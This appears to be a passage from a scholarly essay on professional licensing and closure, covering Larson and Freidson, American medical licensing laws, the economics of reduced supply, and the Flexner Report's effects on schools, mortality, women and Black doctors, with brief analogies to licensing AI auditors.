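In *Professions Today*, Larson criticises her own book as too abstract and general, mainly because she relied on other historians' work instead of original documents. She says one of her most serious mistakes was to assume that a profession existed as a united group from the start. Elizabeth Popp Berman's study of English medicine before the reform of 1858 showed that reformers first had to work hard to create a united profession. Mackert made a similar complaint about closure theory. The steps from knowledge to protection are therefore easier to see in hindsight than they were at the time, and most of the people taking them probably had no overall plan.

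Muzio and colleagues' warning about relying on British and American history also applies to the order of Larson's steps. In Germany the state set strict examinations because it wanted better administrators and teachers, and professionals did not control the examinations. The examinations still helped some professions escape overbearing patrons. Larson now accepts at least two models, one that starts with associations and one that starts with the state. She also regrets neglecting the internal politics of states and universities, which do not exist simply to receive professions' requests.

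Larson says she ignored how far the classic professions were male and white, and calls this a grievous omission. German primary school teachers tried to raise their status through training, as secondary teachers had done with state support, but Larson says gender was an insurmountable obstacle. The mostly female social workers of the 1920s also failed, in a welfare bureaucracy that men controlled. Occupations that take the same steps can get different results because of who their members are.

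Accounting historians have disputed whether the model fits accounting. Matthews (2017), in *Accountants and the professional project*, argues that accountants in Britain and the United States never needed a monopoly on the work. They wanted only the exclusive right to call themselves chartered accountants or certified public accountants, so that clients could tell them from untrained competitors. In Friedman's terms, they sought certification rather than licensure. Matthews adds that leading accountants always recruited heavily from social classes below their own, and that accountants have probably not risen in status since they founded their societies.

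The point about titles is strong for the early period. It is weaker for later company audits, because the law came to limit who could sign them, which gave titleholders a monopoly on that work. The evidence on recruitment counts against the idea that accountants were protecting their own social class. It is less informative about whether they were limiting numbers, since an occupation can admit poor men's sons but very few of them.

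Lee (2021), in *Larson and socio-economic closures in public accountancy professionalization*, replied that most of Matthews's criticisms were not well-founded. Lee reviewed three decades of research in leading accounting journals and found it consistent with Larson's phases and with specific acts of closure. He described her project as an ideal model, a deliberately simplified picture to compare with real cases, and said that historians had used it to introduce and explain their material rather than to test it. This answers the charge of misuse, but it also makes the agreement weaker evidence for Larson's account, because historians who choose her terms to explain their material are likely to report events that suit those terms.

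An older case supports the idea of closure. *Monopolistic professional closure, family credentials, and examination procedures in the Venetian College* describes how Venice's nobles founded a college of accountants in 1581 and required an examination for entry. Until then, accounting had been reserved for the "original citizens", families of Venetian descent that had never done manual work. The examination threatened their privilege, but they found ways to keep it while formally following the new rules, and came to control the college. The evidence is thin, because officials sold many Venetian records to a paper factory as scrap, and the study had only two written examinations to examine. The case also fits Larson's model less well than it fits closure theory, since the government, not the accountants, started the college. It does show that incumbents can take control of an examination that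 a government introduced to let others in.

### Freidson's defence of professional control

The American sociologist Eliot Freidson had earlier examined how doctors' market power made overcharging and poor treatment possible, but he later defended professional control. *Professionalism* (Freidson, 2001) compares it with a free market, where consumers are in charge, and a bureaucracy, where managers are. If a patient with a cold wants antibiotics, a doctor who only wants to please customers will prescribe them. A doctor who answers to a manager may have to follow whatever rule keeps costs down. A doctor who answers to her profession can refuse because antibiotics do not cure colds.

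Freidson presented professionalism as an ideal type, so he did not claim that real doctors always behave like this. He argued that each arrangement needs its own kind of knowledge, training, career and ideology. On this view, the belief in service that Larson analysed as a justification for privilege also helps make professional control work. He concluded that political attacks on the professions endangered their ethical independence more than their privileges. By ethical independence he meant their ability to resist when others want to use their knowledge to maximise profit and efficiency without also providing its benefits to everyone in need.

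A monopoly can support this kind of independence. If a hospital may hire only licensed doctors, it cannot replace a doctor who refuses to do something dangerous with an unlicensed person. If her colleagues would refuse too, the hospital has to give way. Larson's account gives a reason for caution, since the same protection shelters doctors who never refuse anything. Larson also objects that Freidson drew too sharp a line between professions and bureaucracies. Most professionals are now employees, and senior doctors in teaching hospitals often help to manage the system they work in. She finds it more useful to study the different forms professionalism takes inside organisations.

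She adds that a group can copy the professions' methods without any sense of a calling, and seek privileges merely as a strategy. Freidson's defence therefore depends on whether members use their protection to refuse improper demands, and whether their colleagues support them when they do. Evaluators employed by AI developers do not yet have that protection. If one declines to approve a system, no licensing law prevents the company from giving the job to someone more willing.

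## Reserving work by law: what licensing does to price, access and quality

Freidson hoped that laws reserving work for licence holders would let professionals resist improper demands, while Friedman feared that the same laws would let them overcharge.

### What a licensing statute contains

Most licensing statutes define a reserved act (work that outsiders may not do), put a board in charge, set the requirements that applicants must meet, and punish people who practise without a licence. West Virginia's medical law of 1882, reprinted in the report of the U.S. Supreme Court's *Dent v. West Virginia* (1889), is a good example. It reserved the practice of medicine, surgery and obstetrics, and put the State Board of Health in charge. An applicant could qualify by showing a diploma from a reputable medical college, swearing that he had practised in the state for the ten years before March 1881,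 or passing the board's examination. Anyone who practised without the board's certificate risked a fine of $50 to $500, a jail term of one to twelve months, or both.

How many outsiders a licensing law affects depends on how it defines the reserved act. *Occupational Licensing and Maternal Health* (Anderson, Brown and colleagues, 2020) describes early American laws on midwives. In Missouri, a woman could deliver babies without a licence if she charged nothing and did not make a profession of it. Utah made exceptions for emergencies and for places with no licensed practitioner. Illinois's Medical Practice Act of 1877 covered anyone practising medicine "in any of its departments". It did not use the word "midwife", but the new State Board of Health decided that it applied to midwives too. A board can therefore extend its control to more work without a new vote in the legislature.

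West Virginia's ten-year rule was a form of grandfather clause, which exempts established practitioners from a new test. Such clauses make a law easier to pass because the people with the most to lose have less reason to fight it.

### Why practitioners sit on the boards

Legislators cannot examine a surgeon themselves. Justice Stephen Field's Supreme Court opinion in *Dent* anticipated Arrow's point that patients cannot judge a doctor's skill, and concluded that they have to rely on a licence from a body that can. The people able to judge a doctor are mostly other doctors. Practitioners are also more willing than the public to do the work of licensing, such as revising examinations. Redbird (2017), in *Occupational licensing has no effect on wages*, notes that senior members of the occupation make up many American boards. Architects draft the guidelines for architects, and instructors from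 cosmetology schools set the standards for hairdressers.

This arrangement gives the examiners a financial interest in stricter requirements. An architect on the board has fewer competitors if fewer applicants pass, and an instructor has more students if the required course is longer. Standards can rise too far even if both act in good faith, because people who went through a long training easily come to think of it as the minimum.

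Boards also have considerable discretion. The West Virginia legislature did not define a "reputable" college, so the board did, and under its definition a doctor who had practiced for six years was breaking the law. A legislature can add lay members to a board, but they, like patients, have difficulty judging expert work and will often defer to the experts about what an examination should contain. American competition law now sets some limits on boards whose members regulate their own competitors.

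### How American doctors lost their licences and regained them

American doctors had licensing laws early in the nineteenth century and lost them. The sociologists Jacob Habinek and Heather Haveman, writing for the LSE's business blog, traced physician licensing in all 33 states of the period and the District of Columbia between 1787 and 1860. By 1825 two-thirds of the states licensed physicians. Many had delegated licensing to the state medical society, and the penalty for unlicensed practice was sometimes only nominal, according to *The Thomsonian movement, the regular profession, and the state in antebellum Connecticut* (2010). Between 1830 and 1850 the states repealed these laws almost as quickly as they had passed them.

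Habinek and Haveman found two routes to the repeal of medical licensing. In states such as New York and Pennsylvania, rival healers led the campaign. They included the Thomsonians, who followed Samuel Thomson's herbal system, homeopaths, and "eclectics", who borrowed from several schools. These groups founded their own colleges and, from 1830, published at least as many journals as the regular doctors. An 1832 cartoon in a Thomsonian journal showed a regular doctor driving his patient into a swamp of disease with a club of calomel, a widely prescribed mercury compound. In the South and along the frontier, politicians mattered more. The Democrats of Andrew Jackson's time opposed exclusive laws "for the benefit of the few at the expense of the many", and repealed licensing where they controlled the legislature.

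Organised rivals and a party hostile to monopolies explain when doctors lost their monopoly better than the failure of their treatments does. The treatments were often useless, and patients who could see no difference between a regular doctor and a Thomsonian had little reason to defend the regular doctor's privileges. But medicine had been no better when the states passed the licensing laws, while the organised rivals and the hostile party were new.

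Repealing medical licensing laws increased the supply of doctors. *The Early Development of Medical Licensing Laws in the United States 1875-1900* (Hamowy, 1979), published in a libertarian journal, cites 1860 census data showing more than 55,000 physicians, or 175 for every 100,000 people. Hamowy thought this was almost certainly the highest proportion in the world. The figure is good evidence that open entry brings in more practitioners, but it doesn't show how good they were.

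Medical licensing returned in the 1870s. A year after the Illinois act of 1877 took effect, the state's board estimated that it had driven out at least 1,400 people who were practising medicine without a degree or a licence. According to Sandvick's *Licensing American Physicians* (2013), almost every state and territory had some kind of medical licensing law by 1900, and regular doctors first promoted these laws to marginalise their competitors.

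Advances in bacteriology eventually strengthened doctors' case, but, as Larson pointed out, doctors were already winning before they had many results to point to. The design of the new laws probably helped them more at first. West Virginia accepted a diploma from a reputable college "in the school of medicine" to which the applicant belonged, so a homeopath with a respectable degree could qualify. Organised rivals who had helped defeat the earlier laws could now get licences, while the badly trained of every school were excluded. In Parkin's terms, the rival schools had practised usurpation and then joined in exclusion. A board of health issued the licence instead of a medical society, which made it look more like a public health measure than a club's privilege.

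Frank Dent had practised medicine in Newburg, West Virginia, since 1876, so by March 1881 he had only about half of the ten years' practice that the law required. He had a diploma from an eclectic college in Cincinnati, but the board refused it. A jury convicted him of practising without a certificate, and the court fined him $50. Dent's lawyer argued that a man's practice was his property, like his house, and that the state could not take it away through an arbitrary board.

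The Supreme Court accepted that the right to continue in a profession was often very valuable and that a state could not take it away arbitrarily. But it upheld the law because it thought a state could protect its people from ignorance and fraud. A requirement was valid, however strict, if it was appropriate to the profession and a person could meet it through reasonable study. Field distinguished the case from two 1860s decisions in which the Court had struck down loyalty oaths for clergymen and lawyers.

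Like Friedman, the Court looked for requirements unrelated to the work, which he treated as one sign of self-interest. But it did not consider whether a relevant requirement did more good than harm, or whether the people who set it would profit from it. It mainly let the state judge whether a requirement was needed. The historian James Mohr has written a book about the case, and the University of Oregon's *Tell Me Mohr* describes the decision as constitutional approval for the deliberate creation of a new profession. States could now raise the standard for new doctors with little fear that the courts would stop them, and higher standards later helped to close many medical schools.

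### How a smaller supply changes prices and incomes

An invented example shows who gains and who loses when licensing reduces the number of practitioners. Suppose a town has 100 foot specialists, each of whom gives 1,000 treatments a year at $50 each. A new law requires them to complete a course to keep practising. Twenty do not complete it, and the other 80 work as much as before.

The effect on price depends on how easily clients can do without treatment. Economists measure this by the price elasticity of demand, the percentage change in the amount people buy when the price rises by one per cent. Suppose the elasticity is initially -0.5, so a one per cent price rise makes people buy half a per cent less. Suppose also that demand is linear, so each extra dollar reduces purchases by the same number, here 1,000 treatments. The town can now supply 20,000 fewer treatments, so the price must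 rise by $20 for demand to match supply.

| | Before the law | After the law | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practitioners | 100 | 80 | -20% |
| Treatments a year | 100,000 | 80,000 | -20% |
| Price of a treatment | $50 | $70 | +40% |
| Total fees | $5.0 million | $5.6 million | +12% |
| Income per practitioner | $50,000 | $70,000 | +40% |

Clients spend more in total and get less treatment. If they had been more willing to go without treatment, with a price elasticity of demand of -2, the price and each practitioner's income would have risen by only 10 per cent, and total fees would have fallen by 12 per cent. A licence is therefore worth most to practitioners when their clients have few alternatives, as sick people usually do.

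Most of what clients lose goes to the remaining practitioners, who collect an extra $20 on each of 80,000 treatments, or $1.6 million a year. The town as a whole loses from the 20,000 treatments that clients no longer buy. Each was worth between $50 and $70 to the client, on average about $10 more than it used to cost, so the loss is $200,000 a year. This assumes that the 20 people who left earn as much in other jobs. The loss is larger if they earn less or if the course is expensive.

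Now suppose that the 20 were careless, and that one in every 20 of their treatments caused an infection that the patient could not foresee and that cost the patient $1,000. The infections would cost $1 million a year. The law prevents them at a cost of $200,000, so the town is $800,000 better off. Patients are still worse off, because they save $1 million in infections but lose $1.8 million through higher prices and missed treatments. The same law can therefore be good for the public as a whole, very good for practitioners and bad for patients.

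The result changes again if the 20 who drop out of the course do so because they cannot afford the fees, and are no more careless than anyone else. On average, only four of the careless specialists then leave, and the law prevents $200,000 of damage, which just cancels the loss. Whether a licence helps the public depends heavily on whether its test identifies the people who do harm, and nobody yet knows which test would do so for AI auditors.

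### What licensing does to pay and numbers

The Mercatus Center, a research centre at George Mason University that is critical of licensing, reports that state licences covered 5 per cent of American workers in 1950 and nearly 20 per cent in 2000. Using a survey of workers, the economists Morris Kleiner and Alan Krueger estimated that 29 per cent were licensed in 2006, including those with federal licences. According to Anderson and colleagues, they also found that licence holders earned 11 to 18 per cent more than comparable people without a licence.

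Comparing individuals cannot settle whether the licence caused the higher pay, because licence holders tend to be older and better educated and may differ in ways that surveys do not record. *A Welfare Analysis of Occupational Licensing in U.S. States* (Kleiner and Soltas, 2022) tried to avoid this problem by comparing whole occupations, whose licensing rules vary by state. Minnesota licenses dental assistants, for example, and Wisconsin does not. The paper used the Current Population Survey, a large government survey that has asked about licences since 2015, to estimate the share of licensed workers in each occupation in each state. It then compared each occupation with the same occupation in other states and with other occupations in the same state.

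They estimated that licensing an occupation completely raises its wages by 15 per cent and hours per worker by 3 per cent, and reduces the number of workers by 29 per cent. Together, the last two figures mean that the occupation does about a quarter less work. A higher price with a smaller volume favours Friedman's reading over Arrow's, by the test set out earlier. But Arrow was partly right, because clients were willing to pay more for licensed workers, which offset 80 per cent of the price increase.

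Overall, licensing reduced the value that workers and clients together got from the occupation by about 12 per cent. Workers bore 70 per cent of this loss because newcomers have to pay for the required training, and the higher wage covers only about 60 per cent of its cost. Workers whom a grandfather clause exempts get the higher wage without that cost, which would explain why established practitioners so often support licensing.

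Kleiner and Soltas acknowledge limits to their estimates. These are probably somewhat too large, because people misreport whether they hold a licence; only about 83 per cent of lawyers in the survey reported one. The method works only where states differ in their licensing, so it cannot measure the effect of licensing doctors or lawyers. When Kleiner and Soltas extended their results to occupations that every state licenses, they found that licensing probably increased welfare there. The estimates also leave out neighbourhood effects, such as the risk that careless construction work poses to passers-by.

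### Why Redbird found the opposite

The sociologist Beth Redbird studied 4.5 million workers in about 500 occupations over 30 years and found that licensing had no lasting effect on wages. She searched statutes and administrative codes in all 50 states to find out when each occupation became licensed, then tracked its wages for years afterwards. The typical weekly wage fell by only 0.19 to 1.23 per cent. The number of workers rose by more than 7 per cent, the proportion of women by about 2 per cent, and the proportion of Black workers by more than 3 per cent.

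Redbird's explanation is that unlicensed occupations are not really open. An employer with no standard way to judge applicants may hire a friend's nephew. Under licensing, an applicant without connections can look up the requirements, attend a school set up to teach them and show an employer proof of competence. She does not present this as a complete success for women, who still tended to cluster in the lower-paid jobs within licensed occupations.

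Deyo, Kleiner and Timmons (2018) raised several objections to the study in *A Response to “New Closed Shop”*. They calculated that the study had fewer than ten workers for each combination of state, year and occupation. It left out the self-employed, who make up about 14 per cent of licensed workers, and its main estimate of employment lacked a proper comparison group of unlicensed occupations. It also counted everyone in an occupation covered by a licensing law as licensed. Every state licenses engineers, for example, but most engineers can work without a licence.

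The point about small numbers is weaker than it looks, since a statistical model can combine many small groups, and Kleiner's later study with Soltas used the same government survey. The point about coverage is stronger, because if many of the workers counted as licensed did not need a licence, the measured effects would shrink towards zero, which could hide a rise in wages. But that error would not turn a fall in employment into a rise of 7 per cent. States might have licensed occupations that were already growing, which would produce such a rise even if licensing had no effect.

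The two studies also made different comparisons. Redbird followed occupations after a licensing law passed, many of them manual, while Kleiner and Soltas compared places where more or fewer workers held licences. Deyo and colleagues objected that averaging notaries with dentists hides the effect of the harder licences, which may partly explain why the results differ. A short course with a published syllabus can help an outsider into a job, while several years of unpaid training can keep the same person out. Even so, the evidence for higher wages is broader than the evidence against it, because studies that identify which workers hold a licence have repeatedly found a wage premium.

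### Did licensed midwives save lives?

The best evidence that licensing can improve quality comes from American midwives. In the early twentieth century most women gave birth at home, attended by one doctor or one midwife, so any effect of a midwife's skill should show up in maternal deaths. Twenty-two states began to require licences at different times between 1900 and 1940. Anderson and colleagues compared the change in maternal deaths after each law with the trend in states that had not changed theirs, adjusting for factors such as the number of doctors and the quality of water and milk.

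Licensing midwives reduced maternal deaths by 7 to 8 per cent. Midwives attended only about 40 per cent of births before the First World War, so the reduction among their own patients may have been around 18 per cent. The main worry is that states with midwife laws were also becoming cleaner for other reasons. But the laws had no link with deaths from tetanus, or from blood poisoning unrelated to childbirth, which cleaner conditions should also have reduced. The reduction in maternal deaths was larger in cities, where officials seem to have enforced the laws more strictly, and in states that required midwives to graduate from a recognised school.

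The number of midwives does not suggest a severe shortage. The estimated supply of professional midwives rose slightly, but the estimate is too uncertain to rely on, and nobody counted the untrained neighbours who also delivered babies.

Doctors had campaigned for these laws, and some wanted to abolish midwives. They blamed midwives for childbed fever, an infection that caused about half of maternal deaths, although studies at the time found higher death rates among women attended by doctors than among those attended by trained midwives. Several states forbade midwives to use forceps or give drugs, which kept them subordinate to doctors in Abbott's sense. The laws protected the doctors' position but also saved mothers' lives, so a self-interested campaign for a law is poor evidence that the law is harmful.

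Many of the entry requirements for midwives were modest. Mississippi had no examination and judged applicants on their character, cleanliness and intelligence, and on whether they called a doctor to difficult births. Other states gave basic instruction in hygiene and in recognising danger signs. This training was cheap and dealt directly with a common cause of death.

Tightening existing licensing rules has usually achieved less than introducing them. Anderson and colleagues cite a study which found that American Air Force recruits from states with the strictest licensing of dentists had no better teeth than other recruits, although basic dental work cost more in those states. A first licence can remove people with no training, whereas a stricter one mostly affects applicants who would have been competent anyway.

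## Controlling who is trained: American medicine and the Flexner Report

A licensing board can license only people whom some school has trained. American doctors gained much more control over the supply of new doctors when they began to use accreditation to influence which schools survived. Accreditation lets a board turn away an applicant because of where she studied, even if she could pass the licensing examination.

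### Why the schools were poor

In the nineteenth century most American states let anyone with a degree from a chartered medical school practise, and charters were easy to get. *Shut Down and Shut Out* (Moehling, Niemesh and Thomasson, 2019) describes the effect on teaching. Professors often owned the school and lived on students' fees, so they had reason to admit as many people as they could. When Charles Eliot became president of Harvard in 1869, its medical school took any student who paid. The course was two four-month terms of lectures, with no compulsory laboratory work or experience with patients. Students had to pass only five of nine oral quizzes, each lasting five minutes. When the army and navy began to examine doctors applying to their medical services, only a quarter passed.

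A school that raised its standards alone risked losing students to less demanding schools. Harvard lengthened its course in the 1870s and enrolment fell, so its administrators took over the medical school's finances and paid the professors salaries instead of letting them divide the fees. A school without a university to support it could not easily do the same. Johns Hopkins went furthest. From 1893 it required a bachelor's degree for admission, then gave students rigorous training in the sciences and two years of clinical instruction.

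This is a good argument for a common standard. Larson's point that an occupation may need some protection before it can train people properly also applied to schools, because no school could demand much while its competitors demanded little.

### How a private grade became binding

In 1904 the American Medical Association (AMA) set up a Council on Medical Education, which had no power to close a school or refuse anyone a licence. In 1905 the AMA recommended that medical students finish high school and then study for five years, including a year of basic science. The Council surveyed the schools in 1906 and found that most fell far short. The AMA then developed a system for rating schools as A (acceptable), B (could be improved) or C (needed complete reorganisation).

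The Council did not publish its first results. It feared losing the support of American-trained doctors, according to the AAO-HNS Bulletin (2014), a magazine for American ear, nose and throat surgeons. In 1908 the Council asked the Carnegie Foundation for the Advancement of Teaching to make its own survey. According to *Medical specialty certification in the United States*, the Council wanted to promote its reforms and hasten the end of weak schools. The Foundation's president, Henry Pritchett, appointed Abraham Flexner, an educator who was not a doctor. Flexner looked independent, but N. P. Colwell of the Council travelled with him, and both sides understood that he would not mention the Council's own findings.

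Flexner inspected 155 schools in the United States and Canada between January 1909 and April 1910, collecting information on their entrance requirements, teachers, finances, buildings and courses. In June 1910 the Foundation published his findings in *Medical Education in the United States and Canada* (Flexner, 1910), now usually called the Flexner Report. He described some schools as frauds and thought most of the 155 should close. The San Francisco Examiner ran the front-page headline "Three-Quarters of Doctors 'Quacks'".

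The Flexner Report's bad publicity mainly hurt doctors who were new to an area. *Reporting versus Reputation* (Andrews, 2022) used annual medical directories to follow doctors in the parts of New York State that had no local medical school. Among doctors from badly reviewed schools, those who had arrived in an area within the previous two years became about three times more likely to move away or retire after the report. Andrews found no such effect on doctors who had been there longer. Patients who already knew a doctor seem to have trusted their own experience, or their neighbours', more than a stranger's opinion of his college. A reform that depended on patients' choices would have left most practices alone.

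State boards could do much more, because they decided whether a school's graduates could practise at all. Flexner told a meeting of the boards in Chicago in February 1911 that "the power to examine is the power to destroy". According to *National Confederation of State Medical Examining and Licensing Boards* (1911), an account of the meeting, he wanted the boards to insist on a proper school education before medical study, refuse to recognise unfit schools, and test applicants' practical skills. The meeting adopted these recommendations on the advice of a committee of three doctors, including Colwell.

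By 1914, 31 boards were refusing to recognise low-grade colleges, and 18 either lacked the power or did not use it. *Indents* (1914), a column for dentists, reprinted these figures from the Council's account of its first ten years. The boards needed a list of low-grade colleges, and in earlier years many had used one published by the state of Illinois. The Federation of State Medical Boards, founded in 1912, accepted the AMA's rankings as authoritative, according to the University of Houston's *The Flexner Report*.

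Suppose a student in 1914 is choosing between an A school and a C school. Both courses last four years. His home state still accepts the C school's diploma, but 31 other boards don't, so only the A school would let him practise wherever he later wants to live. If enough students choose the A school for this reason, the C school loses the fees it needs to build the laboratories that would raise its grade. The AMA's grade, which has the force of law in most of the country, therefore also affects schools in states where it has no legal force.

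Congress did not have to act because the states already regulated medicine. Their legislatures passed more than 400 separate laws on medical practice between 1875 and 1915, according to the Regulatory Transparency Project's *Promoting a More Adaptable Physician Pipeline*, and after *Dent v. West Virginia* the boards faced little risk from the courts. Royal Copeland, a New York doctor at the 1911 meeting, thought federal control was impossible for the time being, but argued that state control would bring all the same benefits if the states recognised each other's licences. A private body that graded courses for AI auditors could gain legal power in the same way if regulators began to accept only graduates of courses it approved.

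Whether a school could meet the standard then depended partly on money. Johns Hopkins spent $110,000 on full-time departments of medicine, surgery and paediatrics in 1913, and patients' fees covered only $10,000 of it. In 1919 the General Education Board, a Rockefeller charity, estimated that even a small modern school needed at least $1 million. Students' fees could not raise that much, so schools increasingly depended on rich donors, a university or the state to survive.

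National History Day's *Immediate Reform*, a student history project, quotes the scholar Soma Hewa on Frederick Gates, who wanted Rockefeller's endowment funds to serve as a "carrot and stick" for medical schools. The Carnegie Foundation spent its endowment on benefits for college teachers. In its 1909 annual report, quoted in another National History Day project, *The Man, The Moment*, the Foundation refused to admit any university that sheltered an unfit medical school. This gave universities with bad medical schools a reason to improve them or get rid of them.

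### How much of the decline came before the report

Medical schools were closing almost as fast before Flexner's 1910 report as just after it, so the dates do not strongly support popular accounts, which often credit him with the closures. National History Day's *Public Reaction* quotes counts by the historian E. Richard Brown, who found 166 medical schools in 1904, 133 in 1910, 104 in 1915 and 76 in 1929. That is a net loss of about five and a half schools a year before the report and just under six a year in the five years after it. The AMA's own counts differ slightly but show the same trend. *Topics of Public Interest* (1913), a news column for doctors, gives a peak of 162 schools in 1906 and 106 in 1913.

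The number of graduates also fell early, by 31 per cent from 5,747 in 1904 to 3,981 in 1913. The class of 1913 had mostly started its four-year course in 1909, before Flexner's report appeared, although some students may have given up when their schools closed. Moehling and colleagues put the low point at about 2,700 graduates in 1921, so nearly three-fifths of the decline had happened by 1913. Part of the rest was probably due to the First World War, since the class of 1921 entered in 1917, the year the United States joined the war.

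Hiatt and Stockton (2004), in *The Impact of the Flexner Report on the Fate of Medical Schools*, could attribute only 12 closures or mergers among 168 schools to Flexner, though they thought the true number might be nearer 38. Their method was weak because they searched the web for comments on why each school had closed, and such comments are often second-hand, but the result fits the dates.

The more important pressures predated Flexner's report. Schools had begun to adopt longer courses and stricter entry rules on their own, state boards were raising their requirements, and teaching was becoming more expensive. The Council had inspected practically every school four times by 1914, so Flexner's visit was one of several. Moehling and colleagues think his report did not start the transformation but probably prodded some state legislatures to act. It may also have helped reformers raise money,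 an effect that a count of school closures does not measure.

### What happened to patients

Closing bad schools could help patients by removing bad doctors, or harm them by leaving too few doctors. *Medical School Closures, Market Adjustment, and Mortality in the Flexner Report Era* (Clay, Miller and colleagues, 2025) compares American counties between 1900 and 1930 to test which effect was larger.

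They scored each county's exposure to closures by how far away the closing schools were, how many doctors those schools had been producing, and when the schools closed. For example, if a school that had produced 100 doctors a year closed in 1909, the score of a county 100 miles away would rise from that year, but the score of a county 1,000 miles away would not. If the school had produced only ten doctors a year, the nearby county's score would rise by a tenth as much. Distance matters because most doctors settled near where they had trained. Clay, Miller and colleagues (2023) reported in an earlier version of the work, *Medical School Closures and Health Care Market Adjustment in the Flexner Report*, that about 90 per cent of graduates lived within 200 miles of their school. They measured each school's output from its graduates in 1901–04, before most of the closures, so that a school's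 decline in its last years would not distort the score.

The 2025 paper found that medical school closures within 300 miles reduced the number of doctors per person by 4 per cent, even though some doctors moved in and others put off retiring. Infant mortality fell by 8 per cent and other mortality by 4 per cent. Clay and colleagues suggest that this was because there were fewer poorly trained doctors to do harm. These death rates cover everyone in a county, including people who could no longer find or afford a doctor, so they reflect both the harm from scarcity and the benefit from better training.

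The main weakness is that schools did not close at random. If places near closing schools were also cleaning up their water and milk faster than other places, deaths there would have fallen anyway. The size of the effect also depends on how the researchers measure exposure. The 2023 version counted closures within 200 miles and found that infant mortality fell by 4.2 per cent and total mortality by 3 per cent in the average county. The direction is the same, but the exact figure of 8 per cent is uncertain. County averages can also hide losses, because a county's death rate could fall while its Black residents, whose doctors had come from a school that closed, were worse off.

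Other evidence supports this. Moehling and colleagues cite a 2005 study by Marc Law and Sukkoo Kim, which found that state licensing laws in this period reduced entry to medicine and raised doctors' incomes relative to those in other occupations. Deaths from diseases that doctors could treat also fell.

The 2023 version shows that practical nurses, who had less training than professional nurses, filled some of the gap. By 1930 the closures had left the average county with 10 per cent fewer young doctors, and the number of practical nurses grew faster where more schools had closed. The number of professional nurses, who mostly worked alongside doctors, grew only slowly in those places, and the number of midwives did not change. This fits Abbott's theory that a profession that cannot meet demand leaves work for others.

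### Who was shut out

In 1900 women made up 6 per cent of American doctors, and 18 or 19 per cent in Boston and Minneapolis. By 1940 their national share had fallen to 4 per cent. The number of women doctors had grown by only about 300, while the profession as a whole had grown by more than 30,000.

Some of this happened because schools that taught women closed. By 1910, 67 per cent of the schools where women had been at least a fifth of the students had shut, compared with 39 per cent of the others. Moehling and colleagues found no evidence that anyone had singled these schools out. They tended to be small and poor, and many taught homeopathy. Among schools with similar resources and course lengths, those with many women students were no more likely to close.

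Some women welcomed the end of separate colleges for women. Emily Blackwell, who had helped to found one in New York, wrote in 1900 that these colleges had held the doors open "until broader gates had swung wide". But the surviving schools then took fewer women. Moehling and colleagues compared schools before and after they began to require two years of college. The requirement reduced women's share of enrolment by 2.1 percentage points and of graduates by 2.7 points. Women had been about 5 or 6 per cent of students, so their share fell by between a third and a half.

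A lack of college education does not seem to explain the decline in women medical students, because the gap between the numbers of men and women earning college degrees hardly changed over these years, apart from the war. The women who got in were usually better prepared than the men. At the University of Michigan between 1923 and 1926, 85 per cent of women had a bachelor's degree when they entered the medical school, against 44 per cent of men, and the women got higher marks. At Tufts, women were 26 per cent of the graduates in 1902 and 60 per cent of those who received honours, yet the number of women there fell by almost half between 1900 and 1910.

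Moehling and colleagues suspect discrimination against women, though they cannot prove it without records of who applied. Following the economist Gary Becker, they argue that turning away a good student costs a school that needs fees, but costs it less when weaker competitors have closed and more people are applying for each place. Admissions during the First World War support their suspicion. When men were scarce, Johns Hopkins, Cornell and other schools admitted many more women, then cut their numbers sharply in the 1920s, too quickly for a change in women's ability to be the reason.

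An earlier study, which used the dates of state licensing laws, found that the laws had no effect on women's chances of becoming doctors. Moehling and colleagues reply that many schools imposed the new requirements before their states did. By 1940 every school had them, but several states still had not made them law. Any study that dates a closure from its statute, as Redbird's did, may therefore place some of the exclusion in the period before licensing.

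Black doctors had even fewer places to train. Flexner recommended keeping only two of the seven Black medical schools, Howard and Meharry, and the other five closed between 1910 and 1923. Washington University School of Medicine's *1910* quotes his reasons for training Black doctors, which included the risk that Black patients would infect their white neighbours. He wrote that the Black American "must be educated not only for his sake but for ours".

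Campbell, Corral and colleagues (2020), in *Projected Estimates of African American Medical Graduates*, estimated that the five closed schools would have produced between 27,773 and 35,315 additional graduates by 2019 if they had stayed open. In one projection, each school's graduating class grew by 0.9 students a year, the rate at Howard and Meharry since 1930. In another, it grew by 1.3 a year, the rate at Morehouse, a Black medical school founded later. Both projections capped each class at 100 graduates.

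The assumptions are generous. Knoxville Medical College had produced 26 graduates in ten years, yet the slower projection assumes it would have produced another 5,678. Enrolment at Black schools had been falling since 1906, when the medical colleges' association was requiring a four-year high school diploma, which segregation made hard for many Black students to get. Some of the five schools would probably have closed even without Flexner's report. The growth rates also come from schools that survived, and the same donors might not have supported seven schools as well as they supported two. Campbell and colleagues' narrower estimate, which includes only the two schools still open in 1912, is more believable. It gives between 10,587 and 13,403 more graduates.

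The loss of Black medical schools mattered more because white schools did not make up for it. Until the 1960s, Black schools trained nearly all new Black doctors in the United States. In 1968, when medical schools no longer had to segregate, only 2 per cent of medical students were Black. Laws (2021) notes that historically Black medical schools still train a disproportionate share of Black medical graduates.

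Rural patients probably lost as well, though the evidence is thinner. Andrews found that after the report, doctors in New York State became more likely to set up in attractive urban areas, except for those from poorly rated schools. When doctors from poorly rated schools moved, they avoided places with competitors from well-rated ones. Stricter schools may have attracted students who already wanted to live in towns, or their training may have made graduates unwilling to work far from a hospital. Either would leave the countryside with fewer and less well-trained new doctors. Copeland said in 1911 that lower standards would necessarily prevail in "pioneer and undesirable sections" of the country.

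The reform also worked against some of doctors' former allies. Homeopaths had gained a place under many of the licensing laws of the late nineteenth century, but their colleges fell from 22 in 1900 to ten in 1913. Eclectic colleges fell from ten in 1901 to five in 1913, four of which were in class C. *The Flexner Report of 1910 and Its Impact* describes decades of pressure on all unorthodox training after the report. Flexner argued that scientific medicine should test every claim by the same rules, whoever made it. The case for excluding these schools was stronger than the case for excluding women, because it was about what the schools taught.

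### Higher standards and smaller numbers

The fall in deaths supports the view that a professional monopoly protects the public. But doctors also said openly that they wanted less competition. F. C. Waite, a Cleveland doctor, told the state boards in 1911 that the field was "overstocked" and that this reduced the average income. According to the 1913 news column, the country needed about 4,650 new doctors a year to keep the number of patients per doctor constant. Schools had produced 669 fewer, which the column presented as a small but welcome improvement in doctors' finances, worth about one extra family per doctor each year.

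These were the mixed motives that Weber described. Both men and journals could believe they were serving the public. Waite argued that low incomes would keep able people out of medicine and tempt others into quackery. The column insisted the economic benefits were minor compared with the educational and humanitarian ones.

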